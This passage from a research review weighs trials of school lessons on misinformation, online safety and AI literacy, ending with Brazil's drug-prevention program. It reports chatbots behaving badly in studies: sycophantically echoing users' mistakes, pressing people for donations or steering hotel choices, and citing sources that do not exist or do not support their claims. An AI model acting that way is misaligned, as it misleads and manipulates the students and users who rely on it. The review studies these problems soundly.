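In 2020, Guess and colleagues published the best-known test of giving people a list of tips that takes a few minutes to read. They used advice on spotting false news that Facebook had shown its users. Amar and colleagues estimate that the tips improved discernment in India by 0.11 standard deviations, about a third of the gain from their own course. The gain appeared only among urban, English-speaking internet users, and tips delivered face to face to other Indians had no effect. The improvement was still measurable several weeks later in the United States but not in India.

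Inoculation games borrow the idea of a vaccine, exposing people to a weak dose of manipulation so that they recognize it later. In one such game, Bad News, players gain followers by producing fake news with emotional language, conspiracy theories and impersonation. In 2021, Maertens and colleagues reported that the game's benefit lasted at least three months when they tested players repeatedly. When players went two months without testing, the benefit was no longer statistically significant. Amar and colleagues note that a version of inoculation for people without internet access had no effect in India.

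The repeated tests may have worked as practice. If so, a school could follow an AI lesson with a five-minute quiz on new chatbot answers every few weeks, which would take very little extra teaching time. This is a guess based on small experiments with adults, but it would be easy to test.

### Whether lessons only make students more cautious

Some of these apparent successes may only reflect general caution. A person who has just played a game about fake news may rate every headline as less reliable, including the true ones. If researchers test only false headlines, this added caution will look like learning.

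In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed five studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!. When the true and false items were comparable, the games made players more likely to call any item false but did not improve their ability to tell true from false. In 2024, Hoes and colleagues tested media-literacy tips, fact checks and news coverage of misinformation with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones.

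Caution does more harm when most of the material is true, as it usually is with a chatbot. Suppose a student gets 100 answers, 95 right and five wrong, and accepts them all. A lesson that makes the student reject a fifth of all answers, right and wrong alike, will catch one wrong answer but lose 19 right ones. A lesson that improves discernment might catch three wrong answers and lose only two right ones. If students check the answers they doubt instead of rejecting them, they lose only time, but they will soon tire of checking 20 answers to find one mistake.

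Defenders of inoculation have replied with a larger analysis. Simchon and colleagues pooled about 30 experiments using a method that separates discernment from caution, and found that inoculation improved discernment without making people more likely to call everything false. One of the researchers, Sander van der Linden, helped create Bad News, so independent researchers should repeat the analysis. The analysis is still better evidence than five studies of two games, and it makes dismissing inoculation entirely hard to defend.

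The course in Bihar is more direct evidence for schools. Right after it ended, students were slightly more doubtful of true stories and much more doubtful of false ones. Four months later, the added doubt about true stories had mostly faded, but students were still better than the comparison group at telling true stories from false ones. Their belief in true health stories was only 0.06 standard deviations lower, a difference that chance could explain, while their rejection of false stories was 0.33 standard deviations higher.

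Amar and colleagues also argue that a little extra skepticism was reasonable there, because students began by believing nearly everything and even prominent Indian news channels had broadcast doctored footage. That argument doesn't apply well to AI. The students who used ChatGPT on quiz problems ignored correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, so many of them were already too skeptical.

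The objection is therefore serious for short tips and for any lesson that consists of funny chatbot errors, but much weaker for a course that gives students a way to confirm good information. An AI lesson should include plenty of correct answers, some of them surprising, and the teacher should treat rejecting a correct answer as a mistake.

### What Google's online-safety curriculum changed

Harmful use, such as making a sexual fake of a classmate, is a different problem from misjudging a source. The most closely related trials concern online safety and bullying. The most rigorous early trial tested Be Internet Awesome, a free Google curriculum with five lessons on sharing carefully, spotting scams, protecting passwords, being kind and asking for help. The lessons use worksheets, discussion and role-play, and four have accompanying online games.

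Researchers randomly assigned American elementary schools to teach the curriculum during the 2018–19 school year or to wait. They compared 1,072 students in grades 4 to 6 at 14 schools, surveying them before the lessons and again 6 to 12 weeks afterward.

| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Better on three of five questions, such as the meaning of "catfishing" |
| Confidence about handling online problems | Higher on both questions |
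| Privacy habits and attitudes | No significant effect |
| Asking a parent for help | No significant effect |
| Kind and civil behavior online | No significant effect |
| Harassing others online | No significant effect, but the estimate pointed towards more harassment |

Knowledge improved considerably, with the odds of a correct answer about twice as high on each of those three questions. An earlier, non-randomized evaluation of i-SAFE, another American program, had similar results. *A Content Analysis of Youth Internet Safety Programs* (Jones, Mitchell and Walsh, 2014) reports that children remembered what i-SAFE taught but did not change their behavior online.

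After the lessons, students in the program had about twice the odds of admitting to online harassment in the past month, which included making rude comments, spreading rumors or posting an upsetting picture. The difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.078), but the lessons may also have taught students to recognize their own behavior as rude, or may have done some harm. The sample was too small to tell.

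The trial has other weaknesses. Only 19 of about 5,000 schools responded to the invitation, and four of the 18 that the researchers randomized dropped out or had unusable data. In the remaining schools, students in the program were more likely than comparison students to own a phone and use social media. Two comparison schools taught their own internet safety lessons. The trial could have missed a modest benefit, particularly for privacy, since many of these children did not yet post anything online. But a school has no good reason to expect five such lessons to prevent cruelty.

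Students' opinions of such lessons do not settle the matter either. Bickham et al. (2021) evaluated Screenshots, a digital citizenship program for middle schools, and took students' high ratings of its relevance as a sign that schools need such programs. They also urged researchers to study boys and girls separately, because they differ in how they experience and commit online aggression. That seems wise for research on sexual fakes too.

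### What internet-safety lessons left out

Lisa Jones, who had warned with Finkelhor against untested internet-safety programs, later looked for features of other prevention programs that internet-safety educators could use. In *A Systematic Review of Effective Youth Prevention Education*, Jones, Mitchell and Walsh (2014) examined 31 meta-analyses of programs against drug use, violence, risky sex, depression and other problems. Twelve of the 13 meta-analyses that compared active lessons with lectures found that active lessons worked better. All three that compared single sessions with longer programs found that single sessions worked less well.

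Beyond a handful of sessions, though, more teaching made little difference. Eight meta-analyses compared programs of up to about 12 sessions with longer ones. Five found no difference, two favored the shorter programs and one favored the longer ones. Homework and booster lessons a year or more later had some support, but only from a single meta-analysis each. In eight of 13 comparisons, programs for young people at high risk had larger effects than programs for everyone, perhaps because high-risk groups have more problems to prevent.

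These counts are less conclusive than they look. Meta-analyses of the same subject often include the same trials, so 12 out of 13 doesn't amount to 12 independent confirmations. Good features also tend to occur together, so a program with role-play may have better-trained teachers too. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to separate the features' effects. D.A.R.E.'s redesigned program had many of these features and still failed.

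The same researchers then did a content analysis of 33 internet-safety lessons from four well-known American programs to look for these ingredients, examining 16 of the lessons in detail. All four programs had clear lesson plans, and most lessons included discussion, but only one lesson had students practice a skill through role-play. Most learning goals were about knowledge, and no program spent several sessions building skills on one topic. Some exercises looked creative but had students repeat the lesson's message, for example by writing advice to an imaginary victim.

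Lessons on cyberbullying also contained an average of only three of the eight research-based messages that Jones and colleagues looked for, and lessons on sexting had two of five. None told students that most young people do not bully others online or send sexual images. The most common message was to tell an adult, but Be Internet Awesome later had no clear effect on whether children told one. Children may already know that they can tell an adult but expect that doing so would make things worse.

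These materials are more than a decade old, but buyers can still use them to check whether an AI lesson teaches students to do anything. Students can repeat "AI can be wrong" or "never make a fake image of someone" without learning a skill. A stronger lesson on fakes would have students practice what to say when a friend shows them one, and what to do if the friend laughs at them for objecting. A lesson of 15 or 20 minutes has little time for that practice unless more lessons follow.

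### Teaching online harms inside bullying and abuse programs

Jones and colleagues suggest teaching about online harms in programs that already deal with similar harms offline. A bullying program could cover online bullying, and sex education could cover online relationships. Finkelhor, Jones and colleagues argued at greater length in 2020 that online and offline harms overlap so much that schools should build on prevention programs with good evidence behind them.

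Schools already teach about drugs, bullying, sexual abuse, harassment and pregnancy, so they have little time for a separate course on each new technology. Such a course soon shrinks to a one-hour assembly. A bullying program already has the weeks of lessons needed to teach skills, so schools can cover online behavior there. A 2019 meta-analysis by Gaffney and colleagues offers some direct evidence for this approach. Many of the programs that reduced cyberbullying were intensive school-wide programs against bullying.

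The proposal suits fake sexual images well, because their likely causes include wanting to impress friends and not thinking about the victim. A tested bullying program would already have students practice refusing to join in and supporting a victim. A school could change one of the program's scenarios to involve a fake image in a group chat. It could also teach about consent and the law in sex education, where a teacher can explain why a fake image is still harmful.

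A program that worked in a trial may work less well if a school cuts two lessons to make room for AI. Students who make fakes as a joke may not think of themselves as bullies, so a lesson about bullies could fail to reach them. The harm from a fake can also spread faster and further than most bullying, so students need exact instructions for reporting an image and getting it removed. A school should keep the tested lessons intact, add a short new part and compare its results with those of schools that use the original program.

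No trial appears to have tested a lesson about sexual deepfakes yet. None of the studies described here measured whether students made or shared them, so the case for using bullying programs depends on bullying and deepfakes having similar causes. Covering deepfakes in those programs is still more likely to work than holding a separate assembly, because single sessions and lectures have done badly.

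The same approach works less well for other uses of AI. Lessons on emotional dependence on chatbots might fit in a program that teaches lonely students social skills, but they would not fit in a bullying program. No older prevention program deals with accepting wrong answers, so that topic fits most naturally in ordinary history or biology lessons, where students have a reason to care whether the answer is right and may know enough to notice when it isn't.

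### Which checking exercises work on a chatbot

None of the media-literacy trials used a chatbot, so applying their exercises to chatbots takes some guesswork. Most of the exercises depend on information outside the claim itself, such as who published it. A chatbot's answer may come with links, a reference that doesn't exist, or no source.

| Exercise | Where it should still work | Where it breaks down |
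|---|---|---|
| Lateral reading | The answer links to a website or names a study | The answer gives no source to look up |
| Looking for emotional or manipulative language | Rumors and propaganda that someone wrote with AI | Ordinary wrong answers, which sound as calm as right ones |
| Tracing a photo to its origin | Old photos with false captions | Newly generated images, which have no earlier version |
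| Using a fact-checking website | Viral claims | Most homework questions |
| Sorting true and false items | Mixed sets of right and wrong answers | Sets of errors only, which reward rejecting everything |
| Role-playing a correction | Telling a project partner that the chatbot's answer is wrong | Working alone, with nobody to question the answer |

When an answer does give a source, students should open it and find the passage that supports the claim. The website lessons could mostly skip this step, but a chatbot can attach a respectable link to a claim that does not appear on the linked page. Students can then use lateral reading to judge whether the source deserves trust. If a study is invented, searching for its title will usually reveal that within a minute.

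When an answer gives no source, students have to check the claim itself instead of its publisher. They could first pick out the one or two statements the rest of the answer depends on. For an essay on the causes of a famine, that might be the date of a law or the size of a harvest. They would then search for each statement in their own words, look for two sources that did not copy from each other, and compare them with the answer. If they find nothing, they should leave the statement out or write that they could not confirm it.

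Asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" is no substitute for consulting another source, because the student is still relying on the chatbot. The same problem can arise when a student turns to a search engine, since the results page may open with an AI-written summary that the student accepts without checking. Teachers can count a check only when the student has reached a page that a person or organization takes responsibility for.

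Some answers need a different method. A student can test the solution to an equation by substituting it back in, and can often catch an absurd quantity by making a rough estimate first. These checks are faster than searching, but they require some knowledge of the subject.

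## What trials of AI literacy lessons have found

Researchers have published few trials of AI literacy lessons, and most were small, short or limited to adults. The most encouraging result was at a Chilean university, where three emails about how to study with a chatbot raised exam grades. Two days after a workshop in France, middle-school pupils questioned a chatbot more. But no trial has clearly shown that a lesson helps students reject wrong answers without also rejecting right ones. There is also almost no evidence on harmful use.

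### A four-minute text for high school students

An AI literacy lesson can be as simple as a text that students read once. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested such a text on Estonian students in their last year of high school. The text explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next piece of text, showed screenshots of real mistakes, and gave tips on writing prompts. A comparison group read only a general introduction to ChatGPT. On average, students spent 4.3 minutes on the full text and just under a minute on the introduction.

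All the students then worked on eight math puzzles meant for seventh and eighth graders. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. In one puzzle, a man believes that his clock runs five minutes fast and that the correct time is noon, so his clock must show 12:05. ChatGPT put it at 11:55, which made the rest of its solution wrong. Students decided whether to use each solution, and those who rejected one chose from four other answers.

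| | Full text (19 students) | Introduction only (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Correct solutions rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Chance could easily explain the difference in wrong solutions accepted. The difference in correct solutions rejected was statistically significant (*p* = 0.025), which suggests the text increased underreliance.

With only 36 students, the study can't show that such lessons fail. Its results are compatible with anything from a 27-percentage-point drop in acceptance of wrong solutions, which would be remarkable for four minutes of reading, to a 13-point rise. A trial this small would usually miss an effect as large as that of the four-month media-literacy course in India. The paper's title claims more than its data support. Puppart and Aru ask for larger experiments, but they also suggest that any effect of the text is probably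 not large, which their data are too imprecise to support.

The apparent harm is also hard to interpret because the four alternatives never included ChatGPT's answer. A student who said no to a correct solution, then worked through the puzzle and reached the same answer, could no longer give it, and the study counted the decision as rejecting correct advice. With ordinary homework, the same student would have checked the chatbot's work and confirmed it, as AI literacy lessons encourage. The text may have made students distrust ChatGPT, or it may only have made them more eager to solve the puzzles themselves.

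Two other results are discouraging for lessons that just tell students to be careful. Students rejected a wrong solution 69 times but then found the right answer in only 22 of those cases, which is little better than guessing among four options. Students who took longer over wrong solutions accepted fewer of them, but those who took longer over correct solutions also rejected more of them. These are only correlations, but they provide no evidence that slowing down improved students' judgment.

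The evidence on short texts is mixed, because they have worked better in other experiments. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier ones in which a short text made people less likely to follow bad AI advice. In one of them, a five-minute text also made people less likely to ignore good advice. Both experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from a real chatbot.

### A two-hour workshop in a French school

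*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15, a format closer to a normal lesson. Pupils learned how chatbots generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong or incomplete. They discussed common problems in AI answers as a class, then practiced in small groups. Each group received a goal and a first attempt at a prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer, and then rewrote the prompt or continued the conversation if needed.

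Two days later, these pupils and a comparison group that had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. The workshop had not covered these problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three were good and three left out information the chatbot needed, but nobody told the pupils this. The final analysis included 116 pupils.

| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
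|---|---|---|
| Accepted a weak prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a weak prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.38 | 10.29 |

The clearest result is a large increase in follow-up questions (*d* = 0.80). Asking again after a vague answer is a useful habit, and Clerc and colleagues observed pupils doing it rather than asking them whether they would. The gain in scores was smaller, about 0.3 standard deviations, and both groups earned only a little over half the points even with a chatbot's help.

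It is less clear that the workshop made pupils more discerning. They accepted fewer weak prompts, but the workshop's effects on weak and good prompts did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so pupils may have become more reluctant to use any prompt they were given. Two results suggest better judgment. Workshop pupils' ratings of whether the chatbot's answers were correct varied more with the quality of the prompt, as they should have. Pupils in the comparison group scored about four points lower when they replaced a good prompt than when they accepted one, while workshop pupils scored no lower when they replaced one.

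The main weakness is that the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, and Clerc and colleagues did not measure science ability beforehand. The workshop classes could have scored higher because they were already better at science. The analysis also treated classmates as independent of one another, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The difference in scores was only just significant (*p* = 0.040), so it might not remain significant in a stricter analysis, though the difference in follow-up questions is more likely to.

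The researchers also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, more than a fifth of those who attended. Pupils who come to school for an ungraded test at the end of the year are probably more diligent than those who don't. Comparison pupils who were absent that day presumably never entered the study either, which may reduce the bias. But workshop pupils had to be present on two days and comparison pupils on only one, so the workshop group may still have been more diligent.

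A district could reasonably try this workshop, which fits into a school day and comes with free slides and a script in French. Nobody has tested the pupils again, so it is unknown whether the new habits last. The workshop also did not teach or test lateral reading (checking facts against other sources), an important part of AI literacy, so that skill remains untested with chatbots in these trials.

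### Resisting persuasion and false agreement

Two experiments with adults tested lessons about more specific weaknesses of chatbots. Both are less relevant to schools than the French workshop, but they help show whether teaching people how AI works changes what they do.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), people played the part of a language model in a game called LLMimic. Much as a real model does in training, players predict the next word in a sentence, imitate examples of good answers, and then choose the answer that people would prefer. The game takes about 15 minutes. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 American participants then talked with a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, pressed them for money without a charitable cause, or steered them toward certain hotels.

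People who had played the game had 42% lower odds of complying with the chatbot's request (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). Odds are the number of people who comply divided by the number who refuse, so if 50 of every 100 people would otherwise have complied, about 37 would after playing the game. This is a useful effect for a 15-minute game, although the confidence interval also includes a very small effect.

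The game seems to have made people more resistant to chatbots in general. In each of the three situations, fewer players than comparison participants agreed to the chatbot's request, even when it was to help children through a well-known charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but also see signs that players were discerning. Among those who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity than the comparison group did ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43 against $61). This is weak evidence, because it compares only the people whom the chatbot persuaded, and the game may have changed which people those were. Participants also knew that they weren't spending real money.

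It is also uncertain whether learning how models work caused the effect. The game included examples of manipulation and showed how chatbots use emotional appeals, so it may have worked like the inoculation games in media literacy. Players rated their own AI literacy higher than the comparison group did, but these ratings did not explain who resisted persuasion. Designers who want to copy the result should keep the examples of manipulation, because the lesson on training may not be enough.

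The second experiment dealt with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. For *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) recruited 60 adults with little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked options in imaginary survival situations, discussed their ranking with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then submitted a final version. They did this twice before the training and twice after.

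Everyone watched a video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. About half the participants then learned general tips for writing clear prompts. The rest learned more about sycophancy and how to counter it, for example by leaving their own assumptions out of a prompt and asking for criticism and evidence.

The extra training did not improve people's final rankings, and their mistakes still appeared in the chatbot's advice. The only clear improvement was that the chatbot became less likely to put a user's wrong choices in exactly the same positions as the user had (odds ratio 0.26). The training may not account for all of this change, because the chatbot had agreed unusually closely with this group at the start on a related measure. With 60 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement in the rankings.

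People who began with better rankings received better advice from the chatbot, so it gave the least help to those who needed it most. In school, a student with a mistaken idea about photosynthesis may get that idea back in more polished language. Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that better prompting may not be enough to prevent this. That seems right for the weakest students, who may not know which of their assumptions to leave out of their prompts.

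All of these results involve old models. Puppart and Aru collected their data in October 2024, and most of the French pupils used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. Newer chatbots make fewer obvious mistakes, so the same lessons might work differently today.

### Teaching students to use a chatbot as a tutor

The best evidence that teaching can improve how students study with a chatbot comes from two randomized experiments in an econometrics course at a selective university in Chile. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, set up a version of ChatGPT with the course's lecture notes, problem sets and old exams. All students could use it, and the experiments tested different kinds of messages about it.

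Before the midterm exam, a third of the students received three messages encouraging them to use the assistant, one of which gave an example of how to use it to prepare for the exam. Before the final exam, Gallegos randomly chose a new group of about half the students to receive three emails on how to learn with it. The emails told them to treat the assistant as a tutor that explains each step, gave them prompts for producing practice questions and feedback, and encouraged them to verify its answers.

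| | Encouragement before the midterm | Guidance before the final exam |
|---|---|---|
| Students analyzed | 303 | 289 |
| Used the assistant at least once | 11 points higher than 51% | 11 points higher than 49% |
| Exam grade | 0.05 standard deviations higher, not significant | 0.22 standard deviations higher |
| Passed the exam | Not reported | 12.8 points higher than 65% |

If 65 of every 100 students would have passed the final exam without the guidance, about 78 would pass with it. The guidance was three emails, and few school programs achieve as much with so little. Scores rose on questions that required a written answer, where step-by-step practice should help most, but multiple-choice scores did not change. About a third of the comparison group had also seen the guidance, often because a classmate shared it, so the full effect may be larger.

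Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than getting students to use AI. That is plausible, but the two experiments do not prove it. The estimate for encouragement is so imprecise that the true effect could be as large as 0.28 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect found for guidance. The final exam also mattered more to students than the midterm, so they may have been readier to follow advice before it. A direct test would randomly give some students encouragement and others guidance before the same exam.

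The emails may also have worked partly as reminders to study. The comparison group received no emails, so the experiment can't separate the effect of advice about AI from that of a push to do more practice questions. After the guidance, more students said they used the assistant entirely as a tutor. This supports Gallegos's explanation, but it is the students' own account, and Gallegos did not track what they typed. Whether the advice or the reminders helped may not matter much to a school if grades improve, but it would matter to a curriculum designer deciding which to keep.

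A larger trial taught the same kind of skill more thoroughly and found no clear effect on exam results. In *Transforming GenAI Policy to Prompting Instruction*, Xiao, Wen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 979 students in a first computing course at a North American university to one of four lessons. The shortest was a reminder to use AI as a tutor. In the other three, students learned to write a prompt that names the problem, includes the relevant code, asks for hints or a worked example, states their level and tells the chatbot not to give the full solution.

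To test the lessons, the researchers described an imaginary classmate stuck on a programming task and asked students to write a prompt that would help the classmate learn. The table shows how much students' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from the pre-lesson test.

| Lesson | Typical time | Gain right after | Gain six to seven weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 1 minute | 0.08 | 0.06 |
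| Reading comic-style examples | 3 minutes | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Choosing the parts of a prompt | 11 minutes | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Choosing the parts, then writing prompts with automated feedback | 37 minutes | 0.51 | 0.24 |

Students who wrote prompts themselves learned and remembered the most, which fits the advantage of practice over lectures in drug education. They also spent far longer on the lesson, so the trial can't show how much of the difference came from practice rather than extra time. The test also favored the longer lessons, because it gave points for parts of a prompt that only those lessons taught.

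The four groups did not differ significantly on the final exam. The paper's text gives averages from 50% to 55%, while a table gives 67% to 71%, but in both, the students with the longest lesson scored four or five percentage points higher than those who read the reminder. In the table, the gap is about 0.24 standard deviations, similar to the effect in Chile. The two trials may not conflict, since the computing trial may have been too imprecise to confirm a real benefit, but the difference may also be due to chance. The table also shows that students who read the comics for three minutes did as well as those who practiced for 37, which weakens the case that the practice raised scores.

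Xiao and colleagues also excluded more than half of the students from the analysis, keeping only the 431 who completed every stage, including an extra-credit question on the final exam. These 431 were probably more conscientious than the rest, and the students most likely to copy from a chatbot may be among those excluded.

Secondary schools have tried similar teaching, but without a comparable test. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Use AI for Learning*, tried a prompting module in 11 classrooms. Students' prompts improved with practice, and they became more positive about using AI for learning. These results show that teenagers can learn the technique, but not whether they use it for homework. A more positive attitude could also lead some to use chatbots more without using them any better.

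### Warnings and workshops about harmful use

No trial with published results has measured whether a lesson reduces emotional dependence on chatbots. The closest evidence comes from a study of health information with 500 American adults. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed some of them cards about the risks of chatbots, each with an example of a conversation that went wrong. The comparison group saw only the usual brief notice that AI can make mistakes.

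The cards reduced trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations but did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on it. Some of the cards also explained how features of language models cause the risks, which had no clear additional effect on trust or confidence. That is a poor sign for lessons meant to improve students' judgment by explaining how chatbots work, though confidence is not the same as good judgment.

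The effect also depended on what people wanted from AI. After seeing the cards, people became less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a web search for medical questions and for help with a disability or health condition. Their preference for a chatbot for emotional companionship did not change significantly (*d* = −0.07), perhaps because lonely people are looking for something other than accuracy.

This comparison is weak evidence about dependence itself. Zhou and colleagues asked how comfortable people felt using a chatbot or a search engine, but hardly anyone would choose a search engine for company. Asking whether they would talk to a friend instead would have been more useful. The study also measured only attitudes, right after the cards. Still, a school should not expect a list of AI's faults to make lonely students less attached to a chatbot.

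There is even less evidence on sexual deepfakes. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) reports on one-day workshops held in three government schools by Day of AI Australia, which provides free AI lessons. Before the workshops, 7.3% of 205 students said they had made a deepfake and 18.5% said they had shared one. The questionnaire defined a deepfake as any AI-made video, image or audio of someone saying or doing something they had not, so most of these may have been harmless jokes.

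Half of the students knew how to report a deepfake, but only about a third were confident they would know what to do if someone made one depicting them. A lesson could start with these practical skills. Norms education could also use the finding that more than nine in ten students had not made any kind of deepfake. A school would need to collect its own numbers, because girls made up two thirds of this sample.

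After the workshop, students rated their knowledge of AI higher, and 66% recognized that Netflix uses AI, up from 39%. But the researchers had no comparison group and did not match each student's answers from before and after. They compared 205 questionnaires from before the workshop with 163 from after it, and some of the less interested students may not have filled in the second one. Self-ratings are also poor evidence. In the French trial, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about their views and knowledge of AI did not correlate with their scores on the science problems.

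The Australian study could not show whether students stopped making or sharing fakes, because they answered the second questionnaire on the same day as the workshops. Depending on the timetable, some classes took a lesson on careers instead of the lessons on AI safety and misinformation. The study also did not measure sexual fakes, so it gives schools no evidence that the workshops prevent them.

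### Which behaviors the trials have covered

Of the four behaviors that schools want to change, there is the most evidence on accepting wrong answers from AI, and the most encouraging evidence is on handing schoolwork over to AI. The evidence on harmful use has the largest gaps.

| Behavior | Trials | What they found | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting wrong answers | Puppart and Aru; Clerc and colleagues; with adults, Fan and colleagues and Koyuturk and colleagues | More follow-up questions and less persuasion, but no clear improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones | A large school trial that mixes right and wrong answers and tests students months later |
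| Handing over schoolwork | Gallegos; Xiao and colleagues | Higher exam grades in Chile; better prompts but no clear exam gain in the computing course | A randomized trial in schools, with a record of what students ask chatbots to do |
| Depending emotionally on chatbots | Zhou and colleagues, with adults | Less trust in AI, but no change in the preference for it as a companion | Any trial that measures dependence, especially among lonely students |
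| Making sexual fakes of classmates | None; Bergh and colleagues surveyed experience with all deepfakes | No evidence on whether lessons change behavior | Any trial that measures making or sharing them |

The trials with the clearest benefits had students practice or gave them something specific to do, such as asking a follow-up question or requesting practice problems. Those that mainly described AI's faults tended to lower students' trust or acceptance without clearly improving their judgment. Drug education and media literacy show the same pattern. This is a reason to prefer practical lessons, but it doesn't prove that practice made the difference, because the trials also differed in students' ages, subject and length.

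### Trials that could fill some of the gaps

Several more trials appear in the American Economic Association's public registry, where researchers can describe a study before they know its results. None of these entries includes results yet.

The trial most relevant to whether students accept wrong answers from AI has already finished. Xiong's *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (2026) randomly assigned 24 classes with 480 vocational students in Chongqing, China. In four weekly 45-minute lessons, some classes practiced a five-step method for making decisions, with prompts that became shorter each week. Later, students who had used AI in the lessons judged ten pieces of AI advice without those prompts. Some of the advice was sound, and the rest contained factual errors, ignored a constraint, conflicted with the person's values or lacked necessary information. To succeed on an item,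 a student had to respond appropriately to the advice, reach a sound decision and explain why.

This design would penalize general caution, but the results, when they appear, will need careful reading for two reasons. Xiong registered the trial in August 2026, after it was over, so the entry can't prove that the main outcomes were chosen before the data were collected. Among the students who had access to AI, 114 of the 120 who learned the method completed the advice test, compared with 103 of the 120 who didn't learn it.

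*Cultivating Agency in the AI Era* (Zeyang Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger Chinese trial with younger students, planned for about 3,000 seventh and eighth graders in 60 classes. Their regular teachers would give one 45-minute lesson on what AI can do, what people do better and how to work with it. Students could then earn small rewards on tasks such as fact-checking AI content and looking for the reasons behind a direct answer, and would be tested again after three months. The size and follow-up are strengths, but the registry entry is inconsistent. In one place it describes an "anti-fraud" lesson and 25 classes in each group, or 50 in total, so readers will need to check which lesson the students received.

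In *Fostering Critical Thinking Toward AI-Generated Content in Middle School Students*, Ignat (2026) evaluated a five-session program for seventh graders in Romania. The program draws on inoculation and digital citizenship. The study did not assign students at random.

*From Autopilot to Co-Pilot* (Keskar, 2026) describes a trial, due to end on 18 December 2026, that bears on whether students hand over their schoolwork to AI. Up to 1,000 university students learn some economics without AI, with ChatGPT, with ChatGPT after a ten-minute training video, or with ChatGPT after the video and a bonus for good prompts. The researchers will check how often students just paste in the question, and all students will take a closed-book exam. If the training works only with the bonus, that would suggest that students know how to use AI well but need an incentive to do so.

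Two other trials may show whether teaching students about AI is useful, but not whether it makes them less reliant on AI. In the trial Ho and Tan (2025) registered as *Can AI Enhance Learning?*, instructors taught students to use AI for selected parts of a course, and the outcomes include test scores and study habits. In *Using Generative AI Well*, Brenøe and Thieme (2026) are testing a 90-minute workshop with about 2,200 students at 74 Swiss schools. They will measure the quality of students' apprenticeship applications, their performance in practice interviews and where they go after compulsory school, but a student could do well on all three by having a chatbot write the application.

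Only one of the registered trials concerns emotional support. In *Guiding Adolescents’ Appropriate Use of AI for Emotional Support*, Chen, Hu and Liu (2026) plan to teach 300 adolescents how to use AI when they are struggling and compare them with 200 who do not get the lessons. The approach resembles the harm-reduction lessons on alcohol. It could help students who would otherwise use a chatbot badly, but it could also encourage others to start confiding in one.

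The planned outcomes may not show which of these happens, because the main ones are students' reports of their feelings and their school results. The trial could show that students feel better but not whether they have become more dependent on AI or talk less to other people. The 500 students also come from only four classes, so those who receive the lessons can easily pass the advice on to classmates who don't. The trial will run until December 2027. None of these registered trials deals with sexual fakes.

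## Delivering and updating the lessons

Schools rarely teach a curriculum exactly as researchers tested it. They cut activities to fit the timetable, assign teachers who did not ask for the job, and change content that conflicts with local policy. Brazil's health ministry did all of this with Unplugged, a program that had reduced drunkenness and marijuana use in Europe, and students who took its version were more likely to start drinking. Schools will face the same pressures with AI lessons, which they must also update as the tools change every few months.

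### Brazil's two versions of Unplugged

Ordinary teachers give Unplugged's 12 lessons, which last about 50 minutes each and combine facts about drugs with practice in social skills, coping and decision making. Brazil began with a close translation. In 2014 the ministry renamed the program #Tamojunto, slang for "we're in this together", and revised it to fit a national drug policy that favored harm reduction. *The #Tamojunto Drug Prevention Program in Brazilian Schools* (Sanchez, Valente and colleagues, 2017) reports that the ministry cut from the alcohol lesson a sentence telling students not to drink, and added open questions, such as why some people drink without getting drunk.

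Among students who had never drunk alcohol, 35.6% of those in program schools started within nine months, compared with 27.8% in schools without the program. After adjustment for age, sex and city, program students' risk of starting was 30% higher (95% confidence interval 13% to 49%). But the groups did not differ in how many students had drunk, or drunk heavily, in the past month, so many of the extra new drinkers may have tried alcohol only once or twice. The program also seemed to reduce first use of inhalants.

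Outside consultants criticized the changes to the alcohol content, and in 2018 the ministry restored the original. *A cluster randomized controlled trial ... #Tamojunto2.0* (Sanchez, Valente et al., 2021) found that students who took the restored version had 22% lower odds of starting to drink (odds ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.96). After nine months, 63% of program students and 65% of comparison students had tried alcohol. Nearly half of each group had tried it before the lessons, so the gap amounts to about five fewer new drinkers for every hundred students who had not yet started. The program had no clear effect on heavy drinking, the trial's main outcome.

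| | #Tamojunto (2014) | #Tamojunto2.0 (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 72 schools, 6,391 students | 73 schools, 5,208 students |
| Average age | 12.5 | 13.2 |
| Alcohol message | Avoid drunkenness and dependence | Do not drink |
| Teachers | Had to take part | Principals asked who was interested |
| Training | 16 hours | 16 hours, with more on alcohol's harm to teenagers |
| Classes that finished all 12 lessons | 89% | 67% |
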